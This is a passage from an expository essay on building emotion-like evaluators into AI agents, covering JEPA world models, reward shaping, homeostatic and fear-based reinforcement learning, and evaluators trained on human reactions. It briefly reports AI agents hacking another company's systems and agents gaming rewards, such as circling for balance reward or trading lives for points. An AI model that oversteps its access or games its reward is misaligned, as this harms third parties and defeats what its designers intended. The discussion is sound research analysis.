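LeCun has left Meta after 12 years and now has a Paris-based company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), devoted to the approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

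Most of the effort has gone into the world model. LeCun prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the future and leaves out details that nobody could predict. In a September 2026 keynote, which Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* presents in an edited Chinese version, he gave the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, which can't be predicted from the current frame. He advised researchers to give up generative models and language models and work on world models that predict the results of actions and plan towards a goal.

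AMI promises planning with an emphasis on safety and reliability. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, LeCun described the approach as "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models. But the systems that have been built have much simpler objectives than the 2022 paper imagined. *VJEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's proposal as a blueprint without a concrete training objective. The later systems it reviews choose actions whose predicted results come close to a specified goal. For example, an engineer might supply a picture of a tidy table, and the system would look for movements that lead to a similar scene.

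*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) reduces the planning cost of JEPA systems to two terms:

planning cost = distance from the goal + β × uncertainty

The second term penalises plans whose results the model cannot predict with confidence, so it could be seen as a simple kind of caution. Neither term resembles hunger or empathy. A further term would favour plans that cover a wide range of future states, which would be something like curiosity, one of the drives LeCun lists. The same analysis found no JEPA world model that computes this term.

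Researchers have made more progress on the critic. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) notes that these models still support planning only to a limited extent. The team trained a model so that the distance between its summaries of two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. Using this distance as a value function significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict future cost, but only the cost of reaching a goal an engineer has chosen.

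LeCun's own motive is mainly competence. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He answered that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. Better containment may well have prevented the incident, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing what people ask is also a good example of an agent whose objective gives too little weight to harm.

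### Faster learning with the same goals

An emotion-like signal can be very useful to an agent without giving it any new values. Engineers have long added extra rewards to help agents learn. This practice, called reward shaping, can easily go wrong. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that must ride a bicycle to a distant place. If its designer adds a reward for staying balanced, the agent may collect that reward forever by riding in circles.

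Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a rating. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor from the chess example. The agent gains when it moves to a better-rated state and pays when it moves to a worse one. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

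[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the line. Such a sum is called telescoping, and only its two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

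The result holds only if the shaping formula uses the same γ as the agent's objective. In the basic version, Φ depends only on the state, although later researchers extended it to potentials that also depend on the action or the time. If the task ends, every ending must have a potential of zero, or Φ(s_T) will favour some endings over others.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless. The theorem's converse is that any addition to the reward other than potential shaping can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions.

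Suppose that in chess, Φ is the program's lead in material according to the beginner's table, with a queen worth 9, and γ is 1. With material level, the program gives up its queen to force mate on the next move. It loses 9 for the queen, but the potential returns to zero when the game ends, so it gets the 9 back, plus 1 for the win. The total is 1, the same as for any other win from that position. If there were instead a flat penalty of 9 for losing a queen, the program would never get the 9 back. The same win would then total −8, so the program would choose a draw instead.

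The most helpful potential is the true value function. With it, the shaped reward becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is also the bracket in the chess program's learning rule. On average the best action then earns zero and every worse action earns less, so the agent can recognise a mistake as soon as it makes one. Sutskever had this benefit in mind with his lost chess piece. The best policy is the same with or without the value function, which fits his remark to Patel that a value function only makes learning faster. Similarly, in planning, the playground robot needed a critic when it could simulate two moments, but would not have needed one if it could simulate all three.

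A bad choice of Φ can make learning extremely slow. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for common learning methods, shaping makes the agent behave as if Φ had been part of its value estimates from the beginning. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is predictable. Two agents with the same ideal policy can therefore behave very differently in practice, so emotions that only guided learning could still explain a good deal of human competence.

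According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct rewards that lack the safe form's guarantee. These extra rewards may have helped the robots learn faster, but they could have changed what the robots were learning to do.

The guarantee that the added signal won't change the best policy is a problem for a module that is supposed to supply values. If a robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, a designer could add a "compassion" signal in the safe form, with the potential equal to the joy of whoever is nearby. The robot gains reward when it cheers a person up, then loses it when it leaves or the person's mood fades. Kindness therefore adds nothing to its total reward over the whole run, and its best policy is the same as if only parcels counted. To change that policy, the designer has to count the person's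 joy as a reward in its own right, so that cheering someone up can justify a late delivery.

A module meant to supply values must therefore change either the reward or the objective the planner uses to compare futures. Otherwise, it can at most make the agent better at pursuing its existing goals.

### Training reward, planning objective or veto

Designers can use the module as a source of reward during training. It scores what happens, the agent learns a policy that earns good scores, and the engineers can then remove the module. This saves computation after training and works for agents that have no explicit planner. It also supplies the signal during learning, which is when the two patients injured in infancy seem to have needed it. But the agent keeps only the habits that earned reward in training. A playground robot trained with children who cry loudly may have learned to avoid making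 children cry, and could go on hurting a quiet child. Its engineers would have to retrain it to correct the weight on pain.

LeCun puts the module in the planner's objective. The robot then scores each imagined future, so it can be gentle in a game it has never played, provided the world model predicts the pain and the evaluator recognises it. Raising w takes effect at the next planned decision. However, the planner searches for whatever scores best, including futures that score well only because the evaluator is wrong about them. It is also hard to tell whether the world model is good enough. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that in JEPA models, accuracy in predicting the next step is a poor guide to planning performance. Testing the robot on short predictions would therefore not show that it can foresee an injury.

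A veto amounts to an infinite cost on certain plans. The planner makes its plan by some ordinary objective, and the module blocks the finished plan if, say, the predicted pain at any moment exceeds 0.2. Plan A fails this test at its third moment, however much joy it brings. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough joy can always make up for pain. If plan A brought 1.5 joy instead of 0.9, even the robot with w = 2 would choose it, because its cost would be −0.7, lower than the alternative's −0.5. A large enough benefit could also outweigh a broken rule in LeCun's design, since Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints, alongside damage, as one source of the agent's discomfort.

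But a veto only removes options, so it would never lead a robot to comfort a crying child. And if the module blocks every plan while a robot is holding a child in the air, the robot still has to do something. A veto also becomes less reliable if the planner keeps submitting new plans until one passes. If the veto misses one harmful plan in a hundred and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful plans gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

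*LeWAM* (2026), which presents a robot model built on a JEPA, warns briefly that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms. A veto could be one, but only if it has its own source of information. If it uses the planner's world model, and that model fails to predict the child's pain, the veto won't block the plan.

On Damasio's account, human feelings seem to act in several of these places, and engineers could likewise use one frozen evaluator for training, planning and the veto. That would save a lot of work, but if the evaluator failed to detect some kind of suffering, all three would miss it. Separate evaluators trained on different examples would take more work but be less likely to miss the same things.

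## Writing the values by hand: needs, fears and appraisal rules

The most direct way to make a fixed evaluator is to write it by hand. LeCun's drives for a robot suggest that a designer could begin by picking something the agent can measure, such as its battery charge, setting a target level, and scoring the difference from that target. Animals seem to regulate food, water and temperature in roughly this way.

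### Needs with a set point

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used it to define reward. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal level, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to that level. With a single quantity, the rule is:

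need = | set point − current level |

reward = need before − need after

Suppose the set point for energy is 100. An agent at 60 that gains 30 cuts its need from 40 to 10 and gets a reward of +30. An agent at 95 that gains the same 30 ends up at 125, so its need rises from 5 to 25 and its reward is −20. The value of food depends on how much energy the agent already has, as the value of cheese does for a mouse. A designer who doesn't want to punish a surplus can count only shortfalls, which would give the second agent +5. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formalises this variant.

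For several needs at once, Keramati and Gutkin use

D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

where each h is a current level, each h* is its set point, and n is greater than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is 20 units short of food and needs nothing else has a D of 400. A meal of 10 units lowers D to 100, so it earns 300. If the agent is also 40 units short of water, the same meal earns only about 46. Animals behave similarly, since hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example. But this could be a dangerous property in a module that also covered other people's needs. A robot with a nearly empty battery would care less about a child in pain, although nobody had chosen that trade-off.

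This reward looks a lot like potential shaping, with the potential equal to minus the need. However, shaping multiplies the new potential by the discount factor γ, and the homeostatic rule does not. The difference is

homeostatic reward = shaping reward − (1 − γ) × need after the step

In an example with γ = 0.9, two agents start at 60. One eats enough to reach 100 in the first step, and the other never eats. Under shaping, both receive a discounted total of 40, the first all at once and the second in amounts that start at 4 and shrink with discounting. Under the homeostatic rule, the first receives 40 and the second nothing. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, in general, an agent maximises its discounted reward by minimising its discounted deviation from the set point. Homeostatic needs can therefore give an agent a goal of its own, which safe shaping cannot. The result depends on discounting.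 If γ is 1, only the first and last levels count, so an agent could starve for most of its life without penalty if it ate at the end.

Keramati and Gutkin tested the rule against an older experiment in which rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days, as the rats learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, 500 agents could respond to the cue by warming up or do nothing. They gradually learned to warm up, because this kept them closer to the set point over the next 24 hours. The evaluator covered only temperature, and the agents learned to respond to the cue without a hand-written rule about it.

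In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals could learn to avoid deadly extremes in this way without reaching them. But their simulated agent could always reverse a move, so the result may not apply to a robot that can make irreversible mistakes, such as driving off a roof.

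The agent also has to estimate how much something will benefit it. Thirsty animals learn to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals make this estimate from taste. When they added a constant bonus for very tasty food, simulated agents that started 50 units below the set point ate past it and stayed above it. Any measurement that only roughly tracks what an artificial agent needs could mislead it in the same way.

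Robots already show simple versions of this behaviour. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), describes iCub robots with battery sensors that become more cautious and cut back some activities as their power runs down. They do this because a flat battery would stop them from finishing the task, not because anyone programmed anxiety into them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a design in which several sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action.

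All of these needs concern the agent itself, and they give it a reason to protect itself as a side effect. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover social rewards and call this a key challenge. A designer could write a need for company, measured in hours spent with people, but a robot could satisfy it by spending time with someone who didn't want to be there. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) instead couples an agent's needs to a partner's.

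A designer can also limit what the agent does. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes this, using "hormetic" to mean helpful in small doses and harmful in large ones. Its example is an office worker who has a use for five paperclips. Each extra paperclip is worth less than the last, and any beyond five are a nuisance. An AI with the worker's preferences would stop at five, whereas one that simply valued paperclips would carry on indefinitely. The limit can also recover with time, just as another slice of pizza becomes appealing again after a while.

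In this scheme, people suggest the numbers for an initial set of behaviours. The agent estimates the numbers for similar behaviours and asks a person when it finds nothing similar. The values can therefore concern human welfare, but only because people keep supplying them. The scheme also relies on the agent to judge which behaviours are similar, and teasing a friend may look very much like bullying a stranger.

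### Fear of a labelled catastrophe

Learning agents often forget the disasters they have learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a disaster, its recent experience contains only safe situations. The neural network that estimates values keeps adjusting to that experience, so its estimates gradually stop reflecting the danger and the agent can return to it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to keep remembering to avoid them.

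Their solution is a second network, F, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few moves. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program stores the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains F on equal numbers of each and never throws the dangerous examples away. It then subtracts the predicted danger from the target that the agent's value estimates learn to match:

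target = r + γ × (best estimated value from the next situation) − λ × F(next situation)

The designer sets λ, the "fear factor". If F's output is a 0.4 chance of catastrophe, a λ of 0.5 subtracts 0.2 from the target and a λ of 40 subtracts 16.

Lipton and colleagues first tried this in a simple game. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but it dies if it steps off either end. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stay near the top, but with further training it ended up always moving right and kept dying. With a λ of 40 and a warning distance of five moves, all the fearful agents stopped dying within 14 games.

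The warning distance also mattered in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear network gave its warning exactly five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to save the pole. When Lipton and colleagues used a distance of 20 moves, the fearful agents did far better than ordinary ones. They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, and fear raised the score in all three. But in Seaquest, where the player shoots fish underwater and has to surface for air, the fearful agent died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had found a way to trade lives for points. If so, its behavior was similar to that of the playground robot, which accepted a child's pain when the game brought enough joy.

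They also proved a limit on how much fear can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is perfect, and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, the loss is at most λε. With a λ of 0.5 and an ε of 0.02, that is 0.01. With a λ of 40 and the same ε, the loss could be as much as 0.8, so a designer who wants a strong fear has to be much surer that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone.

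The designers hard-code the definition of a catastrophe, the warning distance and λ, while the fear network keeps learning. That definition could include harm to other people. Lipton and colleagues mention a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, so it holds the blade closer and at a steeper angle. If its designers labelled every cut as a catastrophe, it could learn to fear hurting its customers. The evaluator only has to detect the harm after it has happened, which is fairly easy for a cut and much harder for a humiliation. But the robot would have to cut some customers before it learned what leads to a cut.

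In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that last requirement. They compare their method to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. Their agent had to reach a goal along a pavement without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ended the game but gave no penalty. Before the game, they trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of images that approached the danger and 38 that did not. During the game, the agent lost reward whenever the similarity between its last few views and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold. They varied this threshold and ran each version five times, for 1,000 games of up to 150 steps.

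| Fear signal | Average length of a game, in steps |
|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| Fear of single images | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 |

The low and middle thresholds kept the agent alive somewhat longer. But its average task reward never exceeded 0.001, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that start from a known solution. It mostly learned to avoid the street and rarely reached the goal. Sanchez and colleagues compare the lowest threshold to an anxiety disorder, in which people see danger in too many things.

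The fear of single images failed because it gave the agent a small penalty at every step, so the agent's best option was to end the game by walking into the street. A designer who builds distress into an agent therefore has to make sure that the agent can relieve it by doing what the designer wants.

### Joy and distress from the agent's own expectations

According to appraisal theories in psychology, an emotion arises when someone judges an event against their goals, for example by asking whether it helps or whether they can cope with it. Programmers can write such judgements as rules. *Modeling the Experience of Emotion* (2009) describes a logical system in which an agent fears for a goal if it hopes that a plan will achieve the goal but believes that the plan might fail. Under its rules, an agent without a plan feels neither hope nor fear, so a person trapped in a burning building with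 no idea how to get out would not be afraid.

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, needs no separate rules, because he identifies emotions with quantities that a learning agent already computes:

joy or distress = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

A positive result is joy and a negative one is distress. The result is the bracketed term in the chess program's learning rule, so the program that blundered away its queen had, in this functional sense, a distress of 0.5. Hope and fear are the same calculation applied to an imagined future. Broekens describes his six-year-old son looking into a deep ravine without fear while his wife, who was holding the boy, was afraid because she, unlike him, was imagining a fall. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) presented an earlier model that matched hope and fear to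 the value V itself. The later theory ties them to an expected change in value, so a danger that the agent has already taken fully into account no longer produces fear.

These emotions depend entirely on what the agent is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for burglary would feel joy at finding an open window. Like LeCun, Broekens treats pain and hunger as built-in signals, separate from the emotions that come from learned expectations, so someone still has to write the fixed evaluator. Replacing the agent's reward with its joy wouldn't supply values either, because if V is the true value function, this amounts to potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

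Other recent agents compute several appraisals. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), an agent calculates six numbers between 0 and 1 as it acts and passes them to its critic. One of them, "coping potential", is the share of known threats that are outside the agent's field of view. If the agent knows of four threats and can see one, its coping potential is 0.75. To imitate anxiety, the researchers also change the reward by penalising low coping potential. This makes the agent avoid threats, but an agent that could turn its head might also increase its reward by looking away from them. *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise uses appraisals to model psychological disorders in a simple grid world. Both are attempts to understand mental illness, so they are weak evidence about whether appraisals could give an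 agent good values.

In other work, emotion-like signals mostly improve performance on an existing task. Li and colleagues describe a memory network that groups experiences by emotional tone as well as by content. Its accuracy on two data sets was 51.1% and 89.3%, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for versions without emotion. In another system, a language model retrieved a character's memories partly by their emotional similarity to the question. Its accuracy on a test of personality types rose from 37.5% to 50%.

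Some of these signals concern other people. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025), a survey, describes negotiating agents that use emotions to adjust their reward function while they learn what an opponent wants. But an agent can use that knowledge to get a better deal for itself, and nothing in the method makes it care whether the opponent is satisfied.

### A preferred mix of emotions

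Another approach gives the agent a target mix of emotional states. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, considers an agent that chooses between playing Go, playing chess and joining a chat. After each activity, the agent classifies what happened. Winning a game is satisfying, a game that it nearly lost is challenging, and one in which its chance of winning stayed above, say, 70% is boring. The designer gives the agent a "character", the mix of these states that it should experience over time.

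Suppose the character is 50% satisfaction, 30% challenge and 20% boredom, and the agent has learned the following about the two games:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The agent chooses how often to play each game so as to minimise the mismatch

P₁ log(P₁/E₁) + P₂ log(P₂/E₂) + P₃ log(P₃/E₃)

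where each P is a target share and each E is the share it actually experiences. With natural logarithms, playing only Go gives a mismatch of about 0.10 and playing only chess about 0.16. Playing each half of the time brings it to zero. After a run of boring games, the agent can also correct course at once by choosing something that is rarely boring.

These categories don't depend on the content of an activity. Gros considers this an advantage because the agent can apply them to anything new it learns to do. But it is a serious drawback in a module meant to supply human-like values, because if tormenting people in the chat room produced the same mix as chess, the agent would have no reason to prefer chess.

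Adding compassion as a fourth category would not solve the problem, because the agent would try to match a target rather than exceed it. An agent with a 10% target for compassion would treat 20% as an error, and if only suffering people triggered its compassion, it would have a reason to keep some of them suffering. Gros reports no experiment, and detailed tests of the scheme have yet to be developed. He proposes giving people several tasks to choose from and checking whether their choices match an earlier assessment of their character.

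### Starting from what mammals share

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look for values that a designer could build into an AI. They divide human values into three parts: those people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. The AI would start with the mammalian values, for which they use Panksepp's seven emotional systems, and learn the rest by observing people.

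The second step relies on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from someone's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. A program that starts with no information about human values may need many examples, and could do harm while still learning. Sarma and Hay mention a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, but not that the family loves it, and cooks it. If the robot started with the assumption that mammals form attachments, it might need far fewer examples to avoid that mistake.

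They also hope that a shared mammalian base would make human disagreements easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, in which case Thai food would suit both. Some political conflicts may be like this. But FEAR and RAGE are also part of the shared base, so two groups that fear each other may understand each other's motives and still be in conflict.

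Sarma and Hay move between two uses of the seven systems. The first is as an initial guess about what people want. The list could then include RAGE without making the AI angry, and it might teach the AI a great deal about people, but it would not explain why the AI should care about them. The second is as the core of the AI's own goals, which would make rage part of the AI too. This use is closer to the proposed module, and its CARE system does concern others, but nobody has written a formula for CARE. Li and colleagues say this is hard because social emotions have no measure as precise as a battery level or a won game, and because it is difficult to tell which action caused a person's emotional reaction.

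The biology is also uncertain. In a follow-up paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay say a key obstacle is that other researchers may be unable to reproduce many findings in biology and psychology. They began collecting suggestions for studies to repeat before anyone builds on them. They also recommend simulating much simpler animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

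Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, chose the same worm for a different reason. They argue that a person's values can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. In most animals, learned predictions make the inference harder still. The worm can learn to associate cues that occur together but not cues separated in time, so its movements reflect how it evaluates the present. In the module's terms, it has something like an evaluator without a critic.

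"Taxis" is movement towards or away from a stimulus. On their hypothesis, feeling good or bad began as a signal for steering the body, and evolution later turned the same machinery inwards, to steer an animal through its own bodily states. Reward is then the slope of an internal landscape in the direction the animal is moving:

reward = rate of change of log(concentration of whatever attracts the animal)

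Because of the logarithm, only relative changes count, so a worm that moves from a concentration of 10 to 20 gets the same total reward as one that moves from 100 to 200. The worm's bodily state also changes how much each attractant counts, much as hunger changes the value of food in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Sennesh and Ramstead want AI systems to model how people's feelings arise from such bodily signals, because they think this would be a more reliable guide to what people value. That could help an AI recognize human needs, but its designers would still have to give it a reason to meet them.

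## Training the evaluator on human reactions and then freezing it

Nobody has written a formula for compassion, but most people recognise cruelty when they see it. Engineers can therefore try to learn the evaluator from human reactions. For the playground robot, they could do it like this:

1. Collect situations, such as several thousand video clips of adults playing with children.
2. Show the clips to people and record their reactions. The engineers could ask viewers how they feel, measure their pulse, or ask whether the adult did anything wrong.
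3. Train a neural network to predict the reaction from the clip alone.
4. Freeze the network.
5. Attach it to the robot as a training reward, a term in the planner's objective or a veto.

The frozen network can then score games that nobody has filmed. Byrnes has imagined a version that scores how prosocial a situation is. Language-model companies already use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

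*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) places methods on a range from hand-written rules to values learned entirely from data, and argues for combining the two. A frozen evaluator loosely combines them, since it is learned from data but then stays fixed like a written rule.

### Reported feelings

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang et al., 2022) tested whether a network can predict people's feelings about a video. The researchers collected 61,046 clips, averaging about 14 seconds, and removed the sound. About 13 people watched each clip and chose from a list of 27 emotions the ones it evoked most strongly. A prediction counted as correct if the network's top emotion was among the viewers' three strongest. The best network was correct on 68.9% of the test clips. Always answering "amusement" scores 35.7%, which is a fairer baseline than the 11.1% expected from random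 guessing.

In a second data set, viewers compared two clips and chose the more pleasant one. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair only if at least eight of nine viewers agreed. They then trained a network to give each clip a score f, so that

probability that clip 2 is more pleasant = 1 / (1 + e^(f₁ − f₂))

If clip 1 scores 1 and clip 2 scores 3, the probability is 0.88. The best network ordered 86.7% of the test pairs correctly. A network of the same design that had not first been trained to recognise human actions ordered only 63.4% correctly, so predicting how people will feel about a scene seems to depend on recognising what is happening in it. The best network's accuracy would probably be lower on scenes that divide viewers, because the test left those out.

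The data also suggest that a single "joy" term, like the playground robot's, is too crude. When the researchers used only viewers' reported joy to predict which of two clips was more pleasant, they got 51% of the pairs right, which is about chance. With all 27 emotions they got 89.6%. Predicting from joy alone was especially hard in this test because the researchers had deliberately included pairs that evoked similar emotions.

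The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the viewers' choices equally well. This doesn't affect how videos are ranked, but it can change an agent's behavior if a designer uses the scores as a reward. An agent that receives a positive score at every step has a reason to prolong the episode, while one that receives only negative scores may try to end it early, like the fearful agent that walked into the street. The designer therefore has to choose a zero point, because the comparisons don't provide one.

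Mazeika and colleagues never attached their networks to an agent, and they discourage using the annotations in deployed systems. More recent work has trained agents, but on the feelings of simulated people. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user has an emotion score between 0 and 100 that changes after each of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores the simulated user's next emotion as +1, 0 or −1. It compares several possible replies to the same message, and a real person couldn't react to each one as if it were the first.

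Simulation makes data easy to generate, but the reward is only as good as the simulator's model of how people react. Li and colleagues make a related objection to training on human ratings. A chatbot trained that way learns which comforting phrases annotators rate highly, but gets no feedback on whether the comfort helped.

### A driver's pulse

When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the skin, and a sensor on the finger records a smaller pulse. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, turned this response into a reward. Four experienced drivers each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. A network then learned to predict the driver's pulse size, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view out of the car. On the last quarter of each recording, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. The error of random predictions was 0.21 higher on average.

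McDuff and Kapoor then used the network to help train a self-driving car in the simulator:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

A large pulse means a calm driver, so the car received more reward in situations that would have kept a person calm. The three tasks were driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. A crash ended the run with a task reward of −10. The predicted pulse usually fell as the car approached a wall, so the car got a warning while it could still avoid the crash.

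Over ten training runs per setting, cars trained on a mixed reward learned faster than cars trained on the task reward alone. Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, worked best. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by barely moving.

The network might have learned only the distance to the wall. To check, McDuff and Kapoor replaced it with a hand-written term, 1 − e^(−distance to the wall). The car with the pulse network earned more reward and went longer without crashing than the car with the hand-written term. McDuff and Kapoor suspect that the network also learned context, such as the danger of turning fast in a tight space. This is good evidence that human reactions can contain information that a simple rule leaves out, although a rule that included speed would have been harder to beat.

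They also tried phasing the pulse out by setting λ to 1 − 1/n in the nth episode, so that the pulse's weight fell from 100% in the first episode to 1% in the hundredth. This car avoided crashes for longer than one with a constant λ of 0.25. The pulse was therefore most useful early in training, and the car ended up with almost exactly the goal its designers had given it. This supports the argument from competence more than the argument from safety, since a signal that fades can't supply lasting values.

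The car trained in the same maze that the drivers had driven through, so the experiment can't show whether the evaluator would work on an ordinary road. Most of the results also came from a network trained on one man's pulse, which was the hardest of the four to predict, though McDuff and Kapoor report similar data from the other networks.

More recent experiments use brain signals. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic response when a person notices an error. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a decoder, trained in advance, to estimate the probability that an observer has just seen a robot make a mistake, and includes this estimate in the robot's reward. The robot's success rate was 22% with the task reward alone, 37% with the best weight on the brain signal, and 14% with the highest weight. The standard deviations were around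 40 percentage points, so some of these differences may be noise.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), many such systems need calibration for each user or further adjustment during use. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a different signal based on blood flow in the brain and adds it to both the agent's reward and its value estimates. All this work is further from the proposed module than the pulse network is, because the decoder interprets the reaction of a person watching and so can't score a future that a planner has only simulated.

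### A conscience for text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, trained their evaluator on moral judgements. They tested it in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which players type commands and read what happens. Annotators spent six months marking morally significant events in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and grading each event from 1 to 3. Theft is a 2, for example, and murder a 3. The researchers used these marks to measure how agents behaved, and trained the evaluator on other material.

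The games are a good test because their scoring depends little on whether actions are moral. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert solutions were immoral.

Their evaluator was a language model that had learned to predict moral judgements about short everyday scenarios. For each command the agent was considering, the evaluator received a sentence made from the command, such as "I take lantern." If its immorality score exceeded a threshold, the program lowered the agent's estimate of the command's value:

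adjusted value = estimated value − 10 × (1 if flagged, 0 otherwise)

The games' value estimates are small enough that subtracting 10 effectively bans the command, which makes the penalty a veto on single actions. The evaluator received only the command, without the scene, so "I press button." would get the same score whether the button rang a bell or flooded an occupied room.

| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of game completed |
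|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Ordinary learning agent | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| With morality evaluator | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| With pleasantness evaluator | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| With the annotators' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The harm column adds up the grades of the agent's immoral actions. The morality evaluator reduced harm by 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues give 64% in their text, but that doesn't match their averages. About half of the total reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and harm went up in three others. Completion hardly changed, but the agent finished less than 4% of a game, so it had little performance to lose. The expert solutions, which finish the games, score 14.12 for harm, so the ban might hinder an agent that played well much more.

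When the annotators' own labels replaced the evaluator, nearly all the harm disappeared, so the weak part was the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator answered only 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality.

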